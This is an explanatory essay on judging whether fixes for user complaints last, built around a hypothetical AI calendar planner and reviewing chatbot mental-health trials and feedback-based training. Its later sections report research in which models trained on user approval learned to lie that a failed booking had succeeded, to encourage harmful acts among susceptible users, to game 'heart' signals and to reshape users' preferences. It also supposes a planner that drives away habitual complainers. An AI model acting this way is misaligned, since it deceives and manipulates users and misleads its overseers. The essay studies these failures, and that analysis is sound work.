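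The result doesn't show that the participants' problems were unfixable. Everyone in the trial had a chat, so both kinds of conversation may have helped equally, or neither may have helped. The two chatbots in the pilot by Kuta and colleagues also had similar results, but comparison with an untreated group suggested that both had done some good. The wellbeing score was also very general, so it could have missed relief from a specific problem. A single 20-minute conversation is also a weak remedy for most troubles with health, careers or relationships.

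The trial shows that people can take advice without benefiting from it. A planner that counts accepted suggestions as solved complaints would have recorded a success rate of about 75%.

### Getting used to a friendly AI

A one-off conversation can't show what happens as people grow used to an AI. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 UK adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers used Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose internal workings anyone can alter, and adjusted it with a steering vector. This is a fixed pattern of numbers that strengthens a trait when added to the model's internal activity and weakens it when subtracted. At one end of the range, the model joked, professed feelings and showed interest in the user's friendship, while at the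 other it was cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five steering strengths and to conversations about either personal matters or British politics.

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 0–100 scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Roughly half of the change came from people tiring of the relationship-seeking versions, and the rest from people growing to like the relationship-avoiding ones. The friendliest versions were less popular than moderately friendly ones.

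By contrast, the warm and cool versions received almost the same helpfulness ratings throughout the month. Ratings for conversations about personal matters did fall over time relative to those for conversations about politics. People apparently got used to the AI's charm much faster than they changed their minds about its usefulness.

People grew more attached to the AI even as its appeal faded. Kirk and colleagues asked participants each week how sad they felt when the conversations ended. Warm, relationship-seeking versions produced more sadness than cool ones, and the difference widened over time, even though people felt less and less understood. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cool one, one more person developed this pattern. After four weeks, the warm versions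 had no discernible benefit over the cool ones for depression, anxiety, loneliness or general wellbeing.

Growing attachment needn't be a bad sign. Kirk and colleagues point out that human friendships also deepen even as they lose their novelty. But a developer who chose between the versions after one session would have overestimated the lasting difference in how engaging they are almost threefold. Kirk and colleagues see the same problem in AI training, which usually relies on preferences from single interactions and so overstates how much people will like relationship-seeking behaviour later.

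A planner that opened every morning with a warm chat about the day might well receive fewer complaints in its first week. If the developer removed the chat in the second month, people might complain about losing it, even though it had never saved them any time. Those complaints would be real, and restoring the chat would end them, but they wouldn't be evidence that the chat had relieved the original complaint about lack of time. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), which reports a 28-day trial of daily ChatGPT conversations on assigned topics, found that such support shifts people's preferences even when they haven't chosen it. Asking users whether they want to keep a remedy therefore partly measures how the remedy has changed what they want.

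### Purpose-built tools with better results

Trials of mental health apps have been more encouraging. The best evidence of a lasting benefit comes from Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026), in *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*. They recruited 1,964 Mexican women with at least mild psychological distress and gave a random half free access to Mindsurf, an app with an AI conversational agent and exercises based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and take up activities that improve their mood. The other half got access after six months.

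The app improved an index of depression, anxiety, stress and wellbeing by about 0.30 standard deviations after one and two months and by 0.25 after six. Averaged over the follow-ups, 50% of the women with access to the app had at least moderate depression, compared with 62% of those without. Between the first month and the sixth, the reduction in stress halved and the increase in healthy habits such as exercise nearly halved, but the effects on depression and anxiety hardly changed.

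Use of the app fell sharply in the meantime. In the first week, 82% of the women with access opened it, compared with 36% after two months and about 10% after six. Angelucci and colleagues think the women had learned techniques early and kept practising them without the app. A product team looking only at the usage figures might have concluded that the app had failed. The researchers also tested whether longer access helped by randomly choosing some women to keep the full app for six months instead of three. The extra access raised use by 39% but brought no further benefit.

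This seems at first to conflict with an older study of happiness exercises. In *Understanding Long-Term Trajectories in Web-Based Happiness Interventions*, Sanders, Schueller and colleagues (2019) sorted people in two samples by how their happiness changed over three months. In the first sample, 27% improved lastingly and 13% improved for a while and then fell back. In the second, 18% improved lastingly and 14% fell back. Those who kept up the exercises were more likely to be in the lasting group. But people may also keep doing an exercise because it is working, and the women in Mexico could go on practising breathing or better sleep routines after they stopped opening the app. Developers should pay more attention to whether people keep up the habit than to whether they keep using the app.

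The Flourish trial had younger and healthier participants. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to either use the Flourish app or join a waiting list. Over six weeks, the students with the app reported better moods, more resilience and a greater sense of belonging than those on the waiting list, and their loneliness fell faster. Depression, anxiety, stress and negative feelings did not change significantly. Most of the positive results were only just significant. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and another holds shares in it. The researchers acknowledge that, because the trial had no active control, some of the benefit may have come from feeling supported in general.

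A before-and-after comparison can credit a remedy with natural recovery, but it can also miss a benefit, as Flourish illustrates. Students' mindfulness (their attention to the present moment) stayed level in the group with the app and fell in the group without it, so comparing only the app group's scores before and after would have shown no benefit.

The third trial tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau report on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder in *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*. Therabot prompted its users daily for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for four more. At both four and eight weeks, users' symptoms had fallen more than those of the waiting-list group. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as talk of suicide, and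 corrected inappropriate responses from Therabot 13 times.

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that depression symptoms fell by an average of 51% among Therabot users. That figure includes any improvement they would have made on the waiting list. Therabot's effect is the difference between the groups, which is smaller than 51% if the waiting group improved at all.

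### Why the trials disagree

| Trial | People | Comparison | Last measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 UK adults | A chat about hobbies | 2–3 weeks after one chat | No difference in wellbeing |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 UK adults | Cooler versions of the same AI | After 4 weeks of use | No benefit to mental or social health |
| Kuta and colleagues | 147 adults not in psychiatric treatment | ChatGPT, and no intervention | After 3 weeks of use | Both bots beat no intervention on one depression scale |
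| Angelucci and colleagues | 1,964 distressed Mexican women | Access six months later | 6 months, when few still used the app | Mental health 0.25 standard deviations better |
| Cachia and colleagues | 486 US students | Waiting list | After 6 weeks of use | Better mood and less loneliness, no clear change in depression or anxiety |
| Heinz and colleagues | 210 US adults with a disorder or at high risk | Waiting list | 8 weeks, with access continuing | Fewer symptoms |

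The trials that compared an AI with nothing tended to find a benefit, and those that compared it with another AI conversation did not. Any friendly attention might have done as well, but any of several other differences between the trials could also explain the gap. The waiting-list trials tested purpose-built tools over weeks or months, and two of the three recruited people who were already distressed and so had more room to improve. Luettgau and colleagues tested a general assistant, once, on a cross-section of the public.

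General attention is unlikely to explain the whole Mexican result, since the benefit outlasted most of the women's use of the app. To check whether the women were just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, Angelucci and colleagues told a random subset what the study was meant to find. This did not enlarge the effects. The trial still doesn't show which part of the app mattered. The waiting-list trials of Flourish and Therabot both ended while people could still use the product, so they can't show whether any benefit would last without it.

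None of the six tested a calendar or counted complaints. They do give the planner's developer reason to expect that some remedies will last and some won't, and that the first week won't show which.

### Two reasons a benefit can shrink

A trial of a chatbot for heartbreak shows why the developer should plot both groups and not only the gap between them. Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026), in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, assigned 254 people to a single session with the chatbot, usually lasting about 20 minutes, or to a survey alone. Their average distress fell as follows:

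| Fall in distress since the start (points) | After 7 days | After about a month |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot session | 9.2 | 9.8 |
| Survey only | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| Difference | 5.5 | 2.6 |

The advantage halved because the other participants improved; the chatbot users did not relapse. The second column is less certain, because about a third of the participants missed the seven-day survey and the researchers added the one-month survey later as an exploratory check. Here the remedy seems mainly to have helped people recover sooner than they otherwise would have, which is still worthwhile if it spares them three more weeks of misery.

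With adaptation, the treated group's complaints would instead climb back toward the control group's unchanged level. D(t) shrinks in both cases. If the planner's users are catching up, the remedy is a good solution to a temporary problem, such as exam season for the teacher. If they are adapting, the developer needs to know how much of the relief will remain.

### How many people it takes to see the part that lasts

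Suppose that grouping meetings lowers the planner's complaint rate by

D(t) = 1.5 + 2.5e^(−t/3)

percentage points after t weeks, while the control group stays at 12%. The remedy starts with an effect of 4 points. Of these, 2.5 points wear off, losing half of what is left about every two weeks, and 1.5 points last. These numbers are invented, but any remedy with a temporary part and a lasting part will follow a curve of roughly this kind.

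A smaller effect takes more people to detect. If p₀ is the complaint rate in the control group and p₁ the rate in the treated group, the number needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% in a two-sided test, which can detect harm as well as benefit. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. Menzel and colleagues planned their trial to the same two standards.

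| Weeks after the change | Effect (points) | Complaint rate with the remedy | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 8.0% | 880 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 8.7% | 1,340 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 9.6% | 2,570 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 10.2% | 4,570 |
| Eventually | 1.5 | 10.5% | 6,950 |

The lasting effect is less than half the size of the initial one and takes about eight times as many people to detect, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. A developer who planned the trial around the first week would recruit 880 people per group and probably see a clear success. Testing the same people again three months later would give only about a 17% chance of a significant result. Without one, the developer would probably conclude, wrongly but with apparent scientific support, that the relief had worn off completely, and start discounting complaints about scattered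 meetings as coming from people who can't be satisfied.

To guard against this, the developer should report the range of effects that fits the data. With 880 people per group and an observed difference of 1.5 points, the 95% interval runs from about −1.5 to 4.5 points. That range includes both no lasting effect and an effect larger than the initial drop, so it gives no reason to discount anything.

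Two groups of 6,950 make 13,900 people, and the planner has only 10,000. Splitting them evenly would give about a 66% chance of detecting the lasting effect in any one week. Fortunately the planner asks every week. If the developer averages each person's answers over k weeks, and ρ is the correlation between one person's answers in different weeks, the number needed falls to a fraction

(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

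of the original. With eight late weeks, say weeks 13 to 20, and the correlation of 1/11 assumed earlier, the fraction is about 0.20 and the trial needs roughly 1,420 people per group. A correlation of 0.3 would raise that to 2,700. Randomising whole teams costs something in the other direction. If teammates' answers in a given week correlate at 0.05, a single-week comparison with teams of ten needs 45% more people.

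The developer could also limit the trial to the 7,000 users whose calendars fail the check, since the remedy can do little for the rest. If the whole benefit goes to these users, the lasting effect among them is about 2.1 points, and a single-week comparison needs about 3,770 people per group. That is still slightly more than the planner has, so repeated answers would help here too.

How long to wait depends on how fast the temporary part of the effect fades, which nobody knows beforehand. On this curve it drops below a tenth of a point after about ten weeks. The developer can keep measuring until two successive months give similar results, allowing for chance. Stopping early would lead the developer to overestimate the benefit. If all 10,000 users got the remedy, it would prevent about 8,550 complaints in its first year, but a forecast based on the initial 4-point drop would be 20,800.

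### What the remaining complaints mean

After the temporary relief has gone, 10.5% of users with the remedy still complain each week. That is as far as grouping meetings reduces complaints, but the complaint floor may be lower, because nobody has yet tried shortening the meetings, letting people block out their own mornings, or asking the manager whether the Thursday report needs to exist. Since grouping meetings is an acceptable remedy, the best available set of remedies must do at least as well for these users, which makes 10.5% an upper bound on their floor. Any remedy that reduces complaints further would lower this bound, and one that fails would leave it unchanged.

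The trial also can't show which complaints the remedy resolved, because nobody can observe the same accountant in the same week both with and without it. A lasting drop of 1.5 points means 150 fewer complaints a week among 10,000 users, but the remedy might have relieved 150 people, or relieved 400 and annoyed 250 others because their grouped meetings leave no time for lunch.

The developer can learn more about whom the remedy helps by dividing users before the trial according to something they have already said. Suppose the planner asked users which hour they would most like back, and a quarter named a specific hour while the rest said that any free hour would fill up. An average effect of 1.5 points could then mean a 6-point effect for those who named an hour and no effect for the rest. If the trial found that pattern, the planner would have a reason to offer grouped meetings to people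 who can name an hour and to look for a different remedy for the others.

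## Discounting persistent dissatisfaction in training

After the planner has grouped everyone's meetings and the novelty has worn off, 10.5% of users still complain each week. If the developer trains the planner on the weekly survey, those complaints count against whatever it did that week, including things that helped. The developer could try to correct for this by subtracting each person's usual score from every score they give, so that someone who often complains counts against the planner only when they complain more than usual. This has no effect on which answers the planner learns to give in two standard training steps, but elsewhere it can help or do harm.

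### Why the correction often cancels out

Suppose the sales manager gives low scores to everything. He gives −1 to a plan that groups his meetings (A) and −2 to a sympathetic message that leaves his schedule unchanged (B). His usual score is −3, so subtracting it turns the two scores into 2 and 1.

Developers often use comparisons between answers to train a reward model, a program that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. In the standard version, known as the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that someone prefers A to B is

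P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

For the sales manager, r_A − r_B is 1 both before and after the correction, and σ(1) is about 73%. Subtracting any constant b from both r_A and r_B leaves the difference unchanged, because (r_A − b) − (r_B − b) = r_A − r_B.

Nie, Guan and colleagues report in *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) that Meta trained the reward models for its social chatbots on comparisons like these. They found that they could not use a low average score to identify difficult prompts, because scores often reflected things like the length of the conversation. This is unsurprising, since comparing two answers to one prompt doesn't show how either would compare with an answer to another prompt.

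The next step trains the assistant to score well on the reward model without drifting too far from its starting point. In a common form, training maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π gives the assistant's probability of producing each answer, π₀ gives the probabilities it started with, the KL divergence measures how far apart the two are, and β sets the price of drifting. The best solution gives each answer y the probability

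π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute π* into the first expression, which then becomes β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match, so nothing beats π*.

Subtracting b from every reward multiplies each numerator and Z by e^(−b/β), so π* doesn't change. If the planner starts out equally likely to give A or B and β is 1, it ends up giving A to the sales manager 73% of the time, with or without the correction.

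Subtracting a typical score can still make training steadier. The planner learns from a limited sample of answers, so if the sales manager's raw scores are all negative, training makes whichever answers the planner happens to try less likely. The subtraction removes some of this noise without changing the average direction of learning, and developers already commonly do something similar for this reason.

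Only a shift cancels out of the difference between A and B, though. If rescaling stretches the sales manager's scale by a factor of 1.25, that difference shrinks from 1 to 0.8, and the planner would learn to give him A 69% of the time instead of 73%. He still prefers A, but his preference has less influence.

### Ratings from different people about different things

Thumbs buttons rarely produce comparisons. One person likes an answer about a holiday, another dislikes an answer about a night-shift rota, and the developer pools the two ratings. The pooled ratings still reflect how each person usually scores answers and how each topic is usually scored, which would cancel out if one person compared two answers to the same question.

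Suppose the planner answers 1,000 requests about holidays and 1,000 about night shifts, sometimes in a chatty style and sometimes with a concrete plan. People prefer the concrete plans on both topics, but the planner mostly gives chatty answers about holidays and concrete plans for night shifts.

| | Chatty answers liked | Concrete plans liked |
|---|---|---|
| Holidays | 720 of 800 (90%) | 190 of 200 (95%) |
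| Night shifts | 80 of 200 (40%) | 400 of 800 (50%) |
| Both together | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 590 of 1,000 (59%) |

A developer who looked only at the bottom row would train the planner to chat. Subtracting each topic's average (91% for holidays and 48% for night shifts) puts concrete plans ahead by 4.8 percentage points. A reward model that reads the request could in principle learn to make this adjustment, but it may also learn to reward a feature of the answer that is merely more common where people are already pleased.

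*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case at Meta, where researchers trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's messages would get a heart from the user. Only about 0.1% of messages did. People often left a heart as they finished a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one.

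The researchers then trained three versions of the chatbot, giving hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 alongside fixed weights for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the one with the highest weight got 28% more hearts than the one with none. But it said "bye" in 2.8% of its messages, up from 0.7%, and asked about half as many follow-up questions. It sometimes kept saying goodbye to a user who had typed gibberish. Its helpfulness score also fell by 16%.

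Some of the extra hearts were probably deserved, since the chatbot had become more cheerful and the gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Han and colleagues limited the worst of the goodbyes by using the lower weight, and they suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer already scores well on helpfulness. Comparing last messages only with other last messages might also have helped. Nie and colleagues mostly avoided the problem by using trained annotators' comparisons as their main reward. They used predictions of users' behaviour, such as whether someone would keep chatting, only to help select training examples.

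A shared budget raises a similar difficulty. Suppose the planner can give one more person a thorough overnight re-plan, which would raise the librarian's rating from 8 to 8.2 or the sales manager's from 4 to 5. If the planner's reward is the rating of whoever gets the re-plan, it will learn to choose the librarian. If that person's usual rating is subtracted, it will learn to choose the sales manager, whose rating would rise by 1 point rather than 0.2. Rewarding the sum of both people's ratings would also favor the sales manager, without any subtraction, because the total would be 13 rather than 12.2. Always giving the re-plan to the least satisfied person would be worse than choosing either the librarian or the sales manager, because a colleague whose rating stays at 3 whatever the planner does would get it every night.

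### The user who leaves

A constant also matters when the AI can affect how long it keeps receiving scores. Suppose the developer deducts one point from the planner's score for every weekly complaint. The sales manager complains in 36% of weeks even when his calendar has no fault, so the planner loses about 18.7 points over a year. If he gives up on the planner after four weeks, it loses 1.4. The planner therefore scores 17.3 points higher if he leaves, but only 3.1 points higher if it improves his calendar enough to bring his complaint rate down to 30% for the year.

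Training can teach the planner to drive away habitual complainers even if nobody intends it. If the planner sometimes answers them slowly or curtly, and some leave as a result, those cases will score better than the ones in which it was patient. Training then makes slow and curt answers more common. A reward based on the average complaint rate among current users has the same flaw, since unhappy people lower the average by leaving.

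Person-adjusted scoring can remove the incentive. If c is his complaint rate, b the rate the developer allows for and T the number of weeks he stays, the planner's total is

(b − c) × T.

When b equals c, his leaving does not change the score. If the planner then lowers his rate to 30% while b stays at 36%, it earns 3.1 points over the year, as it should.

But the developer has to get b right. With b at about 32%, the partial-pooling estimate for someone with his record, the planner would be roughly two points better off over the remaining 48 weeks if he left. With b at the group's 10%, it would be 12.5 points better off. If the developer sets b too high, at 40%, the planner gains by keeping him, whether or not it is helping him.

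Another option is to score everyone for a full year and keep counting his usual rate of 36% against the planner for each week after he leaves. This also requires estimating his rate, but it stops the planner from scoring better because his complaints have stopped. Adding a heavy penalty for every departure would be a mistake, because some people leave when they retire or no longer need a planner.

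The sales manager's departure is hypothetical, and a system trained only on single answers would have no direct way to learn that the departure increases its reward. Meta's chatbot ended conversations for a different reason, because people tended to leave hearts at the end. Still, its behavior shows that training can make a system end a conversation before the user has finished.

### Four corrections compared

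Suppose a worker usually rates her week 5 and would keep doing so if nothing changed. A redesigned calendar would raise her rating to 8 in the first week, but the rating would soon settle at 6. Shorter meetings would raise it to 6.5 and keep it there, so they are the better remedy in the long run. The table gives the reward for each remedy under the raw rating and four corrections.

| Signal | New design | Shorter meetings | What it assumes | How it can fail |
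|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-week rating | 8 | 6.5 | First impressions last | It rewards novelty |
| Person-adjusted rating | 3 | 1.5 | Her usual rating reflects her, not a lasting fault | It hides old faults and keeps the novelty |
| Delayed rating | 6 | 6.5 | She still answers, and judges by standards the planner hasn't shifted | The signal is weak and her standards may have moved |
| First-week gain × lasting share | 1 | 1.5 | A trial's result applies to her | The trial was too small, or the remedy has changed |
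| Satisfactory level of 6 | 6 | 6 | A rating of 6 means she is well served | It stops too early for some people and never for others |

**Person-adjusted ratings** still favour the new design, because her usual rating cancels out of the comparison. But they hide any long-standing fault in her calendar, because her usual rating already reflects it.

Keeping the usual rating up to date causes a different problem. Suppose the developer moves it by a fraction a of the gap each month:

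b_next = b + a × (r − b).

Each month's reward, r − b, then equals (b_next − b) / a. In the sum over all months, every value of b cancels except the first and last, so the total reward is the overall rise in b divided by a. With a at 0.5, the planner gets 1.5 / 0.5, or about 3 points, for shorter meetings whether they help for one year or ten, so it gets almost nothing for maintaining a good calendar.

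*Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) proposes a model in which people and artificial agents choose goals in much this way. An agent seeks the value of pursuing a goal minus the value it already expects, V − V̂, which falls to zero once its expectations match that value. Gershman connects this to hedonic adaptation. If the worker's ratings already fade like this, subtracting a moving average would remove part of the benefit a second time. Gershman also describes a mixture, V − (1 − α)V̂, which keeps a share α of the value after the surprise has gone. His paper is about choosing goals, not correcting complaints, but the developer could borrow the mixture by subtracting only part of the moving average. A simpler choice is to subtract the worker's usual rating from before the change, without updating it afterward.

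**Delayed ratings** get the comparison right in the example, because by then the novelty has gone, but they are hard to learn from. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Slingshot AI and Cambridge tried to train Ash, Slingshot's mental health chatbot, to make people more likely to come back days later. The predicted chance of return barely differed between possible answers. Choosing answers by that prediction alone raised predicted retention less than half as much as choosing them by a combination of 26 signals, most of them about what users say in their next few messages. The researchers could not use a depression questionnaire at this scale, because surveys are a burden and people drop out. Retention is easy to record but is not the same as wellbeing, although the researchers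 report that the two are correlated on Ash.

A delayed rating can also come from somebody whose preferences have moved. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, write down simple rules for two ways this might happen. Under hedonic adaptation, a preference p drifts back toward a fixed baseline whatever the person experiences. Under mere exposure, the tendency to like what is familiar, it drifts toward whatever v the person keeps being given:

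p_next = p + γ × (v − p).

Suppose a worker wants to start at nine, but the planner keeps giving her meetings at seven. If γ is 0.1 a week, her preferred start after ten weeks is about 7:42. If asked then, she might say the early meetings are fine, and a developer would take this as delayed approval. Waiting helps if adaptation is the stronger process, but it misleads the developer if exposure is stronger. Curmei and colleagues tested the rules only in simulation and do not claim that they fit real users, so the developer can't tell in advance which process will be stronger. A control group that never had seven o'clock meetings would help, because its members could say whether they would want them.

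**Weighting by estimated lasting effect** gives the planner credit for a change in proportion to the share of its benefit that lasts in trials. If a trial finds that the new design keeps a third of its first-week benefit and shorter meetings keep all of theirs, the planner gets a third of the credit for the design and full credit for the shorter meetings. The developer can then train on quick ratings without rewarding novelty. The developer can also use this share to discount complaints, except those about danger or unfair treatment, which keep their full weight.

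This approach seems the most principled of the four, but its reliability depends on the trial. In the trial with 880 people per group, the late effect was so uncertain that the lasting share could be anything from below zero to slightly more than 1. Training also changes what the planner does. If it earns full credit for "shorter meetings", it may learn to cut five minutes from each one, which the trial didn't test.

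**A satisfactory level** removes the reward for going further. With s as the level, the planner receives

min(r, s),

so that flattering someone from 6 up to 9 earns nothing. The case for this rests on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat a measure as the true goal plus an error and ask what happens among the options with the highest scores. The answer depends on how often very large errors occur. If errors follow a bell curve, pushing the measure up goes on helping for a long time. If extreme errors are common enough, pushing further does harm.

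In that second case, the limits are surprisingly strict. By their rough calculation, a measure with a correlation of 0.9 with the goal can safely pick out about the better half of the options, but no smaller a share. Safely picking out the top 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995, which no satisfaction survey comes close to. Nobody knows whether survey errors are of the dangerous kind, but flattery is a plausible source of them, because a flattering answer can earn a very high rating without helping the person.

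Meta found a practical limit after optimizing one version of its social chatbot too far. That version beat its predecessor 70.7% of the time according to a reward model trained on user conversations, but only 43.7% of the time according to one trained on internal conversations. In a live test, its users engaged 2.9% less deeply. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning, and the next three versions improved engagement again. The planner's developer could use the same method with a goal other than engagement.

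The level that counts as satisfactory has to be set from outside the measure, because the measure may not level off on its own. When Zhu and colleagues let their system choose among more candidate answers, from 2 up to 64, predicted retention kept rising with no sign of levelling off. Using one level for everyone also works badly for persistently dissatisfied people. Suppose the level is a rating of 6. The sales manager rarely rates anything above 5, so the planner rarely reaches it and remains under pressure to please him. A polite colleague with a terrible calendar gives it an 8, so training does not push the planner to improve that calendar. It would be better to apply the level to something anyone can check, such as two unbroken hours a day.

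### Lowering complaints by changing the person

None of the four corrections stops the planner from reducing complaints by changing what people want or what they are willing to say. A 2024 analysis suggests that no simple choice of whose judgement to count works as a defence.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Bob, who doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows him one, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. Bob scores the first one −100, because he still has his original preferences, and scores each later one 100. A system that adds up the scores Bob gives at the time gets the highest total over three or more steps by making him a conspiracy theorist.

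Asking Bob only at the end makes this worse. The converted Bob approves of everything, including the first step, so the system benefits from converting him even if there is only one step. Always using his original preferences protects him if he starts out uninterested in conspiracies. But if he starts out as a believer, the system will work to keep him one, even if he later has doubts.

The weekly survey corresponds to adding up Bob's scores as he gives them, and a delayed rating is like asking him at the end. A longer delay can expose harm that takes time to appear, but it also gives the system more time to benefit from having changed someone. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each either rewards undesirable influence in some cases or is too cautious to be practical.

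One of the cautious ones is still useful as a test. A course of action passes only if every version of the person that could result would judge it at least as good as doing nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes. Shorter meetings would probably pass, because the worker would welcome them by both her January and her June standards. A daily message telling her that busy people are important might be welcome in June, but it fails if she would have found it insulting in January. The developer can't question every possible version of her, but it can record what she wants before a change and check later results against both that record and her new opinion.

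Good scores can hide this kind of influence. Curmei and colleagues simulated a recommender that suggested only items in the direction a user's taste was already moving. It did worse than a standard recommender when tastes were fixed, but when exposure changed tastes, it scored better on both satisfaction and variety because it kept the user's preferences moving in circles.

### Training on the users who are easiest to sway

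Later in 2024, some of the same researchers tested for the danger in language models. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

In one setting, the assistant had to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. Users rated the assistant badly when it admitted the failure, and it learned to say that the booking had gone through. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated it well if it encouraged them. It learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training.

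Most real people would not reward that, so the researchers made only 2% of the therapy users do so. The model learned to recognise these users from background details and encouraged only them, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. This model and the original showed no difference on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

The remedies were only partly successful. Adding ordinary safety examples, even when they made up 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the model from lying about the ticket, but the model learned to talk users out of travelling instead.

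Simulated users are the main weakness of these experiments. The researchers decided which users would reward harmful answers and, as they acknowledge, made some of the situations unrealistic. The results show that a model can learn through training to identify such users if they exist and the conversation reveals them, but not how many real users are like this.

For the planner, 2% is 200 people. If all 200 complained every week and the planner learned to persuade them that exhaustion is normal, the complaint rate would fall from 12% to 10%. Grouping meetings produces a lasting drop of only 1.5 points, and an average would not show that persuasion caused the larger drop.

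A related problem occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The company had added thumbs ratings to the reward for that update. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

The update reached everyone on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had noticed a problem, and it changed the model's system prompt before withdrawing the update. Results from the company's automated tests had generally looked good, but none of its launch checks measured sycophancy. The company says that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and probably amplified the problem. But the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so nobody outside the company can say how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down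 ratings contributed to the sycophancy.

The episode supports the general worry raised by the 2024 experiments, that training a model on approval makes it agree with users. The flattery was widespread rather than targeted, enough so that OpenAI noticed within days. A model that flattered only a susceptible 2% of users would probably have been harder to catch. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user ratings look good, and to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is a delayed rating, so it may still reward a model for changing what people are satisfied with.

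Companies have kept training on users' behaviour since then, with more attention to what can go wrong. Before releasing a new version of Ash, Zhu and colleagues tested different rewards on simulated conversations. When they rewarded only agreement from users, signs of distress fell by 1.8 percentage points, but users also wrote about three fewer words per message. The researchers concluded that people were disclosing less, not feeling better. Rewarding longer messages increased both distress and dwelling on problems. Rewarding a combination of 26 signals left distress unchanged, while users expressed more appreciation and positive feeling. A version trained on a combined reward then improved long-term retention among real users.

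The planner's developer can make a similar check. If complaints fall after a round of training, but users' messages get shorter and 7,000 calendars still lack a long free block, the planner has probably discouraged users from complaining.

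## Deciding when to act, repeat or stop

A target it can't reach and a rule for trying harder after each miss are enough to make a planner escalate, even if it has never learned to flatter or discourage anyone.

Suppose the developer wants no more than 5% of users to complain in a week. A simple program, which engineers would call a controller, compares each week's complaint rate with that target and adds half the gap to the planner's effort:

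new effort = old effort + 0.5 × (complaint rate − 5).

Each of the first 1.5 units of effort lowers the complaint rate by one percentage point, until it reaches 10.5%. Grouping meetings can't lower it any further, so additional effort goes into reminders and check-ins that don't relieve anyone.

In the first week the rate is 12%, so the controller raises effort to 3.5 units. The rate drops to 10.5% and stays there, 5.5 points above the target, so the controller adds another 2.75 units every week.

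| After week | Effort (units) | Useful effort (units) | Resulting complaint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 10.5% |
| 2 | 6.25 | 1.5 | 10.5% |
| 10 | 28.25 | 1.5 | 10.5% |
| 52 | 143.75 | 1.5 | 10.5% |

Engineers call this integral windup, because the controller acts on the integral, or running total, of its past errors. Such controllers are common. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) cites a survey of more than 11,000 industrial controllers, 97% of which used PID control (the I stands for "integral"). As 20-sim's *Anti-Windup* explains, once a valve is fully open, commands to open it further have no effect. The running total can then drift to very large values, and the system may take a long time to recover.

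The planner would recover slowly too. If the complaint rate fell to 4% after week 10 and stayed there, the controller would reduce effort by only half a unit a week, so the useless check-ins would continue for more than a year.

It could also get much worse, because useless effort annoys people, and the controller would respond to complaints about check-ins by adding more of them. If each unnecessary unit of effort added only a tenth of a percentage point to the complaint rate, the rate would reach about 24% after half a year, double where it started.

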